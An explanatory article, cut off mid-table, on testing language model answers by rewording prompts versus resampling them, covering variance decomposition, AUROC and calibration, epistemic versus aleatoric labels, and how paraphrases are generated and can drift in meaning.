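# Reworded and Perturbed Prompts as a Test for Language Model Errors

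## What it means to test an answer by changing the question

A large language model is a program that continues a text, and people mostly use it to answer questions. Its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. When nobody has the correct answer at hand, an easy way to look for errors is to ask again and see whether the answer changes. Resampling means sending the model the same prompt several times and comparing the answers. A perturbation is a change to the prompt, such as a rewording, that should leave the correct answer the same, and the test is whether the model's answer also stays the same.

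Repeating a question and rewording it can lead to opposite conclusions about an answer. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, "Is 3691 a prime number?" It answered no and gave 7 and 13 as divisors. They repeated the question three times and got no each time, although the last answer gave the divisors as 7 and 19. They then asked "Is the number 3691 prime?", "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" and "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" The model answered yes to all three, which is correct because 3691 is prime. A user who only repeated the question would have seen four matching wrong answers, but a single rewording would have raised doubt.

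### Why the exact words matter

A language model writes an answer by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. It does not look the answer up. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with the opening "Lionel Messi is a". Messi probably appeared many times in the training data, so "footballer" gets a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities spread over many professions, and whichever one the model picks has a good chance of being false.

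The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) writes this as p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … and so on to the last token. The prompt x appears in every factor as a literal string of words, and the formula has no term for whether two strings ask the same question. Two wordings are therefore different values of x, each with its own distribution over answers, and nothing in the formula requires those distributions to match.

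Temperature (T) is the setting that controls how the model picks from the probabilities. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "No" 90% and "Yes" 10%, it picks them in those proportions at temperature 1. The split becomes 75% and 25% at temperature 2, and about 99% and 1% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

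Resampling draws repeatedly from p(y | x) with x held fixed, usually at a temperature near 1. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest summary of the draws, the share that match the most common answer, so seven matches in eight draws give 0.875. That number estimates how concentrated the distribution is for one wording. If the model puts most of its probability on a false answer, more draws will mostly repeat that answer and won't reveal the error.

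*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 answered "No" with 92% probability to "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" The answer should be yes, because Jay-Z is more than seventeen years older. GPT-3 answered "No" to two paraphrases of the question and "Yes" to two others, always with at least 83% probability. The answers varied little when one wording was repeated (within-phrasing variation), but the model's typical answer varied across wordings about as much as is possible for a yes-or-no question (between-phrasing variation). Total variance is the sum of the two, and resampling measures only the within-phrasing part.

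### Changes that should not matter

There are three broad kinds of perturbation. A small arithmetic problem can illustrate all of them: "The train leaves at nine. The journey takes two hours. When does the train arrive?"

- Rewording: "At what time will the train get in?" replaces the last sentence.
- Reordering: the sentence about the journey time comes before the one about departure.
- Irrelevant additions: "The seats are blue" goes in between.

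A question can be changed in many ways. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, went through 1,024 papers and collected 191 rules for how a system's output should respond to a change in its input. Some rules cover changes that should leave the output the same, such as paraphrasing a text, reversing the order of the sentences in a passage or adding irrelevant sentences. Others cover changes that should alter the output, such as adding a negation to a yes-or-no question. These are useful for testing software but fall outside the definition of a perturbation used here, because they also change the correct answer. Some changes barely affect the text. Gao and colleagues, for example, add line breaks, tabs or extra question marks, and they also replace the standing instruction "You are a helpful assistant" with "You are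 a friendly assistant".

Whether a change is harmless depends on the question. Reversing two facts about a train is safe, but doing the same to two sentences in a story may change the order of events, in which case a different answer is not a sign of error.

### The common procedure

Published methods differ in detail, but most follow the same six steps.

1. Ask the original question, usually at a low temperature, and keep the answer. This is the answer under test.
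2. Make k variants of the question. A language model often writes them. Some methods add an equivalence filter, a check by a model or by people that discards paraphrases whose meaning differs from the original.
3. Put each variant to the model and collect the answers.
4. Compare each new answer with the original one.
5. Combine the comparisons into an agreement score, a number that says how far the answers match.
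6. Flag the original answer if the score falls below a threshold.

Step 4 is harder than it looks because opposite answers can make the same claim. Answering "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as answering "yes" to "Does 3691 have a divisor besides 1 and itself?" Zhang and colleagues therefore have a model compare whole question-and-answer pairs. Exact matching doesn't work for longer answers, so methods use a measure of textual similarity or another model's judgment.

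For step 5, Gao and colleagues use a weighted average: c = (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ). Here sᵢ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the original answer and the answer to variant i, and wᵢ is the similarity between variant i and the original question. Looser paraphrases therefore count for less. If a close paraphrase with weight 0.9 gets the same answer and a loose one with weight 0.5 gets a different one, the score is 0.9 / 1.4, or about 0.64, where a plain average would give 0.5. With equal weights and exact matching, the score is the share of variants whose answers agree with the original. For 3691, that share is 0 out of 3, compared with 3 out of 3 for the repeats of the original prompt.

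The user chooses the threshold, since a stricter one catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) list several ways to handle a flagged answer: declining to answer, checking an outside source, passing the question to a stronger model, or handing it to a human expert.

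These checks count against a call budget, the number of model queries a method may use to check one answer. Five paraphrases take seven calls (one for the original answer, one to write the paraphrases and five to answer them), before any filtering or comparison. Five resamples take six calls in total. Gao and colleagues found that their scores stopped improving much at about five variants, so the number of calls is modest, but a fair comparison between the two methods has to include it.

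A flip is a change of answer after a perturbation that should not have changed it. If the question has one correct answer and the variant really is equivalent, a flip proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. In the 3691 case the original answer was wrong, and the error was wording-sensitive because it vanished under other wordings. Cho and colleagues report a case in which the original answer was correct. They asked GPT-4 whether a description of a man playing implied that he was performing. It correctly replied that the text left this open, but after a paraphrase of the input it replied that the text did imply it. A detector built on the six steps would have marked the correct original answer as suspect. Resampling raises the same kind of false alarm. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about a US senator that ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature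 0 but got wrong in several samples at a higher temperature.

The opposite failure is a persistent error, in which the model gives the same wrong answer to every equivalent wording tried, so comparing the answers cannot reveal it.

### Two ways to grade the score

Since both kinds of mistake occur, researchers need to measure how well an agreement score performs on many questions whose answers they know. They use two main measures for different purposes.

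AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores get 50% and a perfect ranking gets 100%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, then averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by its size.

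In a hypothetical set of 20 answers, ten have an agreement score of 0.9, and 8 of those are right. The other ten have a score of 0.6, and 3 of those are right. The 11 right answers and 9 wrong ones make 99 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 56 pairs the wrong answer has the lower score, as it should. In 37 the scores tie, and each tie counts as half. In the remaining 6 the wrong answer has the higher score. AUROC is therefore (56 + 18.5) / 99, or about 75%. For ECE, the gap between score and accuracy is 0.1 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, so the average is 0.2, or 20%.

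Now change the scores and leave the answers alone.

| Scores | First ten (8 right) | Second ten (3 right) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.9 | 0.6 | 75% | 20% |
| Rescaled | 0.8 | 0.3 | 75% | 0% |
| Same for all | 0.55 | 0.55 | 50% | 0% |

Rescaling removes the calibration error entirely but doesn't improve the ranking, because the scores stay in the same order. In the last row, every answer gets a score of 0.55. Since the model was right on 11 of the 20, this yields perfect calibration but no information about which answers to doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about this way of driving ECE toward zero. A score can also rank answers perfectly while being poorly calibrated. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a score never rises above 0.001 across 10,000 answers and still has a perfect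 AUROC.

Gao and colleagues report that their perturbation method cut ECE by half on average, but also that a higher sampling temperature tends to lower ECE. A higher temperature makes answers diverge more, which lowers all the scores. If the scores were too high to begin with, ECE then falls whether or not the wrong answers' scores fell furthest. A better ECE is therefore weak evidence that a method finds more errors. Their method's scores also correlated more closely with accuracy, which is better evidence. AUROC is the first measure to look at for deciding which answers to check, but ECE is also needed to read a score of 0.8 as "right four times in five".

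### Where the idea comes from

This reasoning is older than language models. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) wanted to test programs whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network, where verifying the answer may be impractical. If every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. A tester can therefore run the program both ways, and a mismatch reveals a bug even if the true distance is unknown. Another example swaps two rows in a system of linear equations, which should not change the solution. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, applies the method to language models, where the corresponding rule is that a paraphrased input should produce the same output. The method took a while to reach natural-language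 systems. The search by Cho and colleagues found no paper before 2018 that applied such rules to these systems and met their criteria.

Researchers had already studied the consistency of question-answering systems when Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a language model gives the same facts when the wording changes. They defined a model as consistent if its behavior stays the same when its input changes but the meaning does not. Their tests used fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", which should end with the same network. BERT-large, a model from 2018, gave matching answers for 61% of such pairs and was right on 48% of the facts. Elazar and colleagues treated consistency as separate from correctness. One of their baselines, which always gave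 the most common answer for each type of fact, was 100% consistent but 23% accurate. Still, the two were related, and an error detector has to rely on that relationship. BERT-large gave matching answers for 65% of pairs when at least one wording produced the right answer, and for 48% when none did.

Resampling, however, became the standard check. SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, takes one response at temperature 0, draws 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1, and gives each sentence of the first response a score between 0 (supported) and 1 (probably invented). In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each of the 20 samples supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1, and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the score is the average. Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 biographical passages by GPT-3, in which people had marked 73% of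 the sentences as at least partly false. It reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 93%. Guessing would give 73% on this measure, so the figure cannot be compared directly with an AUROC. SelfCheckGPT needs no access to the model's internals and no outside database, which helps explain why it has stayed in use. Wang and Zhang included it in their 2026 benchmark.

Resampling does provide information on newer systems. Del and colleagues tested three open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Between two samples and eight, the AUROC of simple agreement rose from 70.6% to 79.4% in mathematics, from 66.6% to 75.5% in other scientific and technical subjects, and from 63.3% to 71.3% in the humanities. But the confidence a model stated in a single run already reached 71.3%, 73.8% and 68.5%. Agreement across eight samples improved on that by about eight points in mathematics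 and fewer than three in the other subjects.

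## Why repeating one prompt can miss an error: the theoretical argument

Del and colleagues found that repeating a prompt helps separate right answers from wrong ones, but repetition measures only how much the answers vary under a single phrasing. The law of total variance explains this limitation.

### Splitting the variation in two

Take a question with two possible answers. Let Y be 1 when the model gives the wrong answer and 0 when it gives the right one. Pick a wording θ at random from a set of equivalent wordings and draw one answer to it. Write p(θ) for the probability of the wrong answer under wording θ, and μ for the average of p(θ) over the wordings. Then

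Y − μ = (Y − p(θ)) + (p(θ) − μ)

Now square both sides and average over many draws. The left side becomes the total variance of Y. On the right, (Y − p(θ))² averages to the typical variance at a fixed wording, and (p(θ) − μ)² averages to the variance of p(θ) across wordings. The cross term, 2(Y − p(θ))(p(θ) − μ), averages to zero because the deviations of Y from p(θ) cancel out at every wording. With E for "average of", this leaves

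Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

Total variation equals average within-phrasing variation plus between-phrasing variation.

Resampling holds θ at the original wording, θ₁. The draws have mean p(θ₁) and variance p(θ₁)(1 − p(θ₁)), and more draws only estimate those two numbers more precisely. They give no information about p(θ) at any other wording, so resampling leaves out the between-phrasing term. It also doesn't estimate the average within-phrasing term, because answers to θ₁ may vary more or less than answers to other wordings.

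### Five wordings of one question

Suppose a question has five equally likely wordings, and the model gives the wrong answer to three of them 95% of the time and to the other two 10% of the time.

| Wording | Probability of the wrong answer | Variance at this wording | Squared distance from the mean of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.1156 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.2601 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.1156 |
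| 4 | 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.2601 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.1156 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.0645 | 0.1734 |

Within-phrasing variance is 0.0645 and between-phrasing variance is 0.1734. Their sum is 0.2379, which matches the direct calculation, 0.61 × 0.39. Wording accounts for 73% of the total variance.

If a user draws five answers to wording 1, the chance that all five agree is 0.95⁵ + 0.05⁵, or about 77%, and the answer they agree on is almost certainly wrong. If the user instead draws one answer to each of the five wordings, the chance that all five agree is 0.95³ × 0.10² + 0.05³ × 0.90², or about 0.9%. Rewording exposes the error but does not correct it, because a majority vote over the five reworded answers would still pick the wrong one about 88% of the time.

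If all five probabilities are instead 0.95, the between-phrasing variance drops to zero and the total variance falls to 0.0475. Sampling one answer to each wording then gives five matching answers 77% of the time, the same as resampling one wording five times, so rewording adds only the work of writing the paraphrases.

If the user had started from wording 2, where the model is right 90% of the time, the five reworded answers would disagree just as often, and a detector would flag a correct answer. Variation between phrasings therefore helps find errors only if it tends to be larger on questions the model gets wrong. The figures from Elazar and colleagues suggest that this is true for BERT-large.

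*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models give the same incorrect response in every sample as often as smaller ones, or more often.

### The same split in entropy

Variance needs numbers, and most answers are text. Entropy works with categories: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where the sum runs over the possible answers. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The corresponding identity is

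H(Y) = H(Y | θ) + I(Y; θ)

The conditional entropy H(Y | θ) is the entropy of the answers at a fixed wording, averaged over wordings. The mutual information I(Y; θ), defined as H(Y) − H(Y | θ), is how much knowing the wording reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is zero only when every wording has the same answer distribution.

For the five wordings, the total entropy of 0.9648 bits splits into 0.3594 bits of conditional entropy and 0.6054 bits of mutual information. The share due to wording is therefore 63% when measured by entropy, compared with 73% when measured by variance. Both figures are correct, so a claim that wording causes some percentage of a model's uncertainty means little unless it names the measure.

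*What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that the between-phrasing part carries information of its own. It used Google's Gemma 2 27B to judge whether a feature in a dataset pushes an outcome up or down. As a measure of how far to trust each judgment, variance across paraphrased prompts had an average AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.714, compared with 0.661 for the entropy of the token probabilities.

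### A question as a set of wordings

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) bases its model of the error on this split. It treats a question as a meaning c that m different token sequences t₁, …, tₘ can express, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" The right answer depends only on the meaning, but a language model learns from sequences. It can therefore overfit by learning patterns specific to some sequences that do not carry over to others with the same meaning.

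Let Q(tᵢ) be the model's answer distribution for sequence tᵢ. Cox and colleagues define the distribution for the question itself as the average:

Q(c) = (1/m) × (Q(t₁) + … + Q(tₘ))

Resampling one prompt estimates Q(t₁), which may be far from Q(c). To show that sampling over paraphrases approaches Q(c), the proof represents the sequences as equal arcs of a circle and steps around it by an irrational fraction of a turn. The Birkhoff ergodic theorem then guarantees that the long-run average over the arcs visited equals the average over the whole circle. For paraphrases drawn independently at random, the law of large numbers gives the same result. The mathematics is sound either way, but the theorem assumes that the arcs are equal, and that assumption is debatable.

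Their measure of spread avoids sorting answers into classes. Entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, so it ignores partial similarity. Cox and colleagues instead convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar texts close together, and compute the covariance matrix of these lists. The sum of its diagonal entries is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. Since the law of total variance holds for each coordinate, it also holds for the sum:

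U_t = U_a + U_e

Here U_t is the total spread, U_a is the average spread within a paraphrase, and U_e is the spread of the paraphrases' mean answers. For yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, this is the calculation in the table above. In the paper's tests on trivia questions, the total spread generally ranked GPT-3.5's errors better when the same number of answers came from more paraphrases.

### The prompt sensitivity ratio

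To diagnose the model as opposed to a single answer, Cox and colleagues calculate what share of the spread comes from wording:

ρ = (U_e + ε) / (U_t + 2ε)

The constant ε is 0.0001 and prevents division by zero. With exact probabilities, the five-wording example has a ratio of 0.73. The ratio doesn't reflect how large the total is, so it is a poor error detector by itself. If every sampled answer is identical, U_e and U_t are both zero and the ratio is ε/2ε, or 0.5, whether the answer is right or wrong.

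A model whose answers don't depend on wording also gets a ratio above zero. For example, a model might answer A or B with equal probability whatever the wording. Coded as 1 and 0, its answers have a variance of 0.25, none of which comes from wording. If we draw two answers per wording and average each pair, the average is 0 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so the averages have a variance of 0.125. Half of the variance appears to come from wording, only because two answers are too few to show that each wording's true average is 0.5.

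The average of n independent answers has 1/n the variance of a single answer. Cox and colleagues therefore use 1/n as the baseline for n answers per wording and count only the excess as sensitivity. The baseline is 16.7% for six answers, 25% for four, 50% for two and 100% for one. A detector that asks each paraphrase only once, at a nonzero temperature, therefore cannot separate variation due to wording from variation due to random sampling, though it can still use their total.

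The 1/n baseline is an approximation. With six wordings and two answers per wording, it predicts a score of 50% for a model whose answers don't depend on wording. If one computes each variance by dividing by the number of values, such a model should instead score about 5/11, or 45%. The two Llama 2 models that Cox and colleagues tested scored 53% to 55% in this design, which is 3 to 5 points above the 50% baseline but 8 to 10 points above the 45% one.

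Sampling noise can leak into the wording term in other studies too. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that repeated sampling accounted for 34% of the variance in how many ideas models produced, while the prompt accounted for only 4%. With one sample per prompt, that 34% would have been easy to mistake for an effect of the prompt or the model. *Brittlebench* (2026), which applies the law of total variance to benchmark scores, treats its estimate of the prompt's contribution as an upper bound. Taking more answers per wording reduces the leakage, as does subtracting the expected noise from U_e. The expected noise is U_a/n if U_a is an unbiased estimate.

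### Rewording as plain noise

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, explain the benefit of rewording without appealing to meaning. They consider a model at temperature 0 that picks between answers A and B. Let d be the margin by which A outscores B before the model converts scores to probabilities. The model's probability for A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), but it picks A whenever d is positive. If rewording adds random noise to d, the share of rewordings that produce A is the probability that d plus the noise stays above zero. If the noise has a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centered on zero, that probability is also 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Rewording would then recover a probability that the model already computes but that a commercial service may not show.

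If so, resampling should work too, and Yang and colleagues accept that it might be enough for good calibration. Combining resampling with rewording adds the two sources of noise and pulls the shares further toward 50%, much as a higher temperature does. If rewording adds the same amount of noise to every question, it only rescales the scores, which can improve ECE but not AUROC. Better ranking requires wording to matter more for some questions than for others, which the model of Cox and colleagues allows.

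The two accounts also depend on where the original prompt lies among its rewordings. The d in the formula is the value for the average representation of all the rewordings, so resampling the original prompt gives the right probability only if that prompt is typical. In the five-wording example, wording 1 is not typical, since it gives the wrong answer 95% of the time, while averaging the five margins gives 71%.

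The evidence from Yang and colleagues is inconclusive. They found roughly logistic noise for one model, Mistral 7B, on a set of school science questions. On the same set, rewording reached an AUROC of 85%, against 74% for the model's own probabilities. Equal noise for every question could not explain that gap. But the method takes the most common answer across rewordings as its prediction, which lowered accuracy from 74% to 60% and meant that the two AUROCs were measured on different answers.

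### Are all wordings equally likely?

The law of total variance holds for any weights on the wordings, but the results depend on which weights are used. Suppose 90% of users type wording 1 and 2.5% type each of the others. The average probability of the wrong answer rises from 61% to 91%, and the share of variance due to wording falls from 73% to 41%.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, raise the same concern about different readings of an ambiguous question. "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could refer to US, Canadian or Australian money, but the US reading is the most likely, so giving all three equal weight misrepresents the ambiguity.

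Equal weights are easier to defend for error detection, where the aim is to find any wording, even a rare one, that changes a wrong answer. But Q(c) is then an average that the tester chose, and there seems to be little reason to treat it as the model's true distribution. In practice, the weights depend on which wordings the paraphrasing model writes. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that its score may get worse if the paraphrases lack diversity. Five near-copies of wording 1 would be little better than five resamples of it.

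### Do the wordings mean the same thing?

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states that this kind of variance split assumes all the prompt variants measure the same thing. The task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring must therefore stay fixed.

A paraphrase can break this rule without looking wrong. Nahum and colleagues use the question of when the series *The Office* ended. A rewording that mentions the American series and one that mentions the British series have different correct answers, and a model that gets both right will appear inconsistent. Applying the law of total variance twice separates the cases:

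total variation = variation within a wording + variation between wordings with the same meaning + variation between meanings

Disagreement between answers is evidence of an error only when the prompts have the same meaning. An equivalence filter is meant to remove rewordings that change the meaning, so that the between-meanings term is zero and the simpler two-part split is valid again.

Filtering does not help if the original question is ambiguous and every paraphrase preserves the ambiguity. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, give the example "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?", where "first movie" could mean his first credited role or first appearance on screen. Paraphrases that keep "first movie" have the same meaning as the original, but small changes in wording could still switch a model from one reading to the other.

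### Does sensitivity to wording mean missing knowledge?

A model that had learned to link a question's meaning to its answer would give the same distribution of answers for every wording. If a model lacks the fact, its answer is a guess that may depend on incidental words in the question.

But sensitivity can arise for reasons unrelated to any particular fact. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, followed pairs of same-meaning prompts through the layers of several small language models. At each layer a prompt corresponds to a hidden state, a long list of numbers. To a first approximation, the change in the log probability of the next token is at most

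(size of the gradient) × (distance between the two hidden states)

where the gradient measures how strongly the log probability responds to changes in the hidden state. An image classifier that they used for comparison mostly drew pictures of the same class together as it processed them. The language models did the opposite: in Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between same-meaning prompts grew from nearly 0 to about 70 across the layers. A large upper bound permits a large change in probability without forcing one, so the stronger evidence is an intervention. When Liu and Chu set the distance to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. Nothing in this mechanism is specific to facts the model never learned.

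Models also make confident errors on questions whose answers they know. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents cases where models had the necessary knowledge but gave wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy (entropy computed after grouping answers by meaning). *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of errors made despite knowing the answer were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. A model can therefore be firmly wrong under one prompt and may still give the right answer under another wording. Such a change points to unreliable recall rather than a gap in knowledge.

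Conversely, a model can lack a fact and still show no sensitivity to rewording. Nahum and colleagues describe a model that reuses one educated guess even when the question's meaning changes, and it could do the same across paraphrases. Sensitivity is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but neither its presence nor its absence shows whether a model has the relevant fact.

### "Epistemic" and "aleatoric"

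Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more knowledge would not remove. Cox and colleagues call the between-phrasing part epistemic and the within-phrasing part aleatoric. They took these names from an older use of the entropy formula, in which θ stands for the model's parameters. In that setting, disagreement between models that all fit the training data reflects what the data did not determine.

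In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the same formula with the aleatoric and epistemic labels swapped. Their θ is a clarification of the prompt, such as one that specifies the country in "Who is the president of this country?" They call disagreement between the clarified versions aleatoric, because training cannot reveal which country the user meant, and treat the remaining uncertainty as epistemic. They acknowledge that this departs from the traditional definition.

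| Use of the formula | What varies | Variation between variants | Average variation within a variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Model parameters | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Cox and colleagues | Paraphrases | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Hou and colleagues | Clarifications | Aleatoric | Epistemic |

The swap makes sense, since clarifications change the meaning of a question and paraphrases should not. Some papers nevertheless apply the label for clarifications to paraphrases, which can be misleading. A survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, classes uncertainty about the input as inherently aleatoric because even a perfect model could not resolve it, and includes the paraphrasing method of Gao and colleagues in this category. But a perfect model would give the same answer to every true paraphrase. Taparia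 and colleagues likewise call disagreement between paraphrases "input ambiguity" and suggest that the user clarify the question. Nahum and colleagues prove that this interpretation can be wrong. If a question has only one meaning but two equivalent wordings produce different answer distributions, a measure of ambiguity based on the answers is above zero. They call this effect "epistemic leakage", and it supports the choice of Cox and colleagues.

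The argument against calling the between-phrasing part "epistemic" is that the method never varies the model. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge but repeats one guess under every wording has zero epistemic uncertainty by this measure. "Aleatoric" fits the within-phrasing part even less well. The number 3691 is prime, which is not a matter of chance, so a better model would vary less both within and between phrasings. One can reply that the terms are relative. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the boundary between them depends on which inputs, outputs and models are considered. Once the model and the prompt are fixed, the randomness of sampling is irreducible, so "aleatoric" is defensible, but only as a description of the experiment.

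Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the definitions contradict each other even in simple cases. Suppose training has left two candidate models, one certain of yes and the other certain of no. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the candidates, but close to its minimum if it is defined as the number of candidates left. They also cite experiments on other kinds of neural networks in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses the terms in yet another way. It classes a confident wrong answer as an epistemic error and a hedged wrong answer as an aleatoric one, so an admission of ignorance counts as aleatoric. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, consider the two-way division too crude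 and classify uncertainty by whether it enters through the input, the parameters, the token probabilities or the decoding.

The wrong label can lead a user to the wrong remedy. Hou and colleagues recommend making the question more specific when aleatoric uncertainty is high and giving the model knowledge when epistemic uncertainty is high. If the question is clear and several wordings of it have passed a sound equivalence filter, there is nothing left to clarify, and the user should check the answer against another source.

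## How equivalent questions are made, and how often their meaning changes

Methods that compare wordings usually use a program to generate the paraphrases. The program sometimes changes a question's meaning by mistake, and the more often this happens, the weaker a changed answer is as evidence of a model error.

### Ways of making variants

The simplest way to make equivalent questions is to ask a language model for them. Gao and colleagues asked ChatGPT for k paraphrases in a single request and told it to keep questions as questions. Oh, Go and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References*, asked for 20 at a time. They were grading programs that write quiz questions, and wanted to compare each program's output with several acceptable versions of the question. It is hard to reword a short question 20 times without changing its meaning. ChatGPT's variants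 of "What is this software found useful for?" include "What does this software excel at?" and "What are the advantages of this software?" Both change the meaning, since software can be useful for invoices without excelling at them, and its main advantage may be that it is free.

An open request for a paraphrase also lets the model choose the kind of change. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) sorted such paraphrases by type and found mostly formal restylings and synonym swaps, with very few changes of preposition. The sorting was rough because their rules accepted many paraphrases that did not belong to the type. Their method asks for one kind of edit at a time: new prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, or African American English. Each request includes examples and prohibitions, such as no synonyms when only the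 prepositions should change. If the answer then flips, the tester knows what kind of edit caused it.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ask GPT-4.1 mini for one paraphrase at a time and add a hint to each request. Some hints are structural, such as reordering the clauses or compressing the sentence, and others set a tone, such as casual, polite or inquisitive.

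Back-translation rewords a question by using a translation program to turn it into another language and back. The wording changes because the two languages never match exactly, so nobody has to specify the edit. These differences can also cause errors, as when a question about a woman is translated into Turkish, which has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and may come back as a question about a man.

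Fixed rules can reword a question without a language model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, use code to replace words with synonyms from WordNet (a lexical database), expand "Who's" to "Who is", put "Hey so" in front of the question, or change "When" to "At what time". The code skips cases where a rule would make the question ungrammatical, such as "What color was it?" It doesn't have to interpret the question, which is an advantage when the question is ambiguous.

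Generators at the other extreme are trained to find wordings that make a model answer incorrectly. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, by rewarding its paraphrases in two stages. In the first stage, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning of the question. Paraphrases that didn't received no reward, and the rest received more the further they differed from the other candidates for the same question. In the second stage, a paraphrase also received no reward unless it made a question-answering model give a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek-V3 scored how wrong the answer was.

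This method is good for looking for weaknesses and producing training data, but poor for supplying an error detector with reworded questions. The generator succeeds when the original answer is right and the new one is wrong, so each success would be a false alarm for the detector.

### When a paraphrase asks something else

The Jay-Z example from Gao and colleagues shows this kind of change in meaning. The original question was "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" One of ChatGPT's four paraphrases began "Is it possible that", which changes the question to whether the event can happen at all. Another began "Is it likely that", which changes it to whether the event has a good chance of happening.

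For example, if the chance of rain tomorrow is 20%, a sensible forecaster would answer no to "Will it rain?" and yes to "Is it possible that it will rain?" Both answers are right, but a detector would count the change from no to yes as a flip.

The mistake happened to do no harm in the Jay-Z case, because the correct answer to all three versions is yes. If we discard the two altered paraphrases, half of the remaining answers match the original, as before. GPT-3 answered no to one of the two faithful paraphrases and yes to the other, so the example still shows that its answer depended on the wording. It also shows that a careful paper can include a non-equivalent paraphrase in its leading example.

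Very small edits can change the meaning too. In the data from Chataigner and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed an engineering candidate "for a software company" to one "from a software company", which turned the hiring firm into the one the candidate was leaving. Synonyms can also change the meaning when they don't suit the context. The same model rewrote a description of a family with young kids that needed a new roommate to say that the family "needed a novel lodger", and the friends who were interested in the room became "fascinated".

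### Mild edits and bold ones

One way to preserve a question's meaning is to change as little as possible, but a near copy tests very little. Yu and colleagues measured both how well paraphrases kept the meaning and how much they varied, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common misconceptions. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. They scored variety from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the paraphrases of a question differed more from one another.

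| Paraphrasing model | Meaning kept | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 0.40 |
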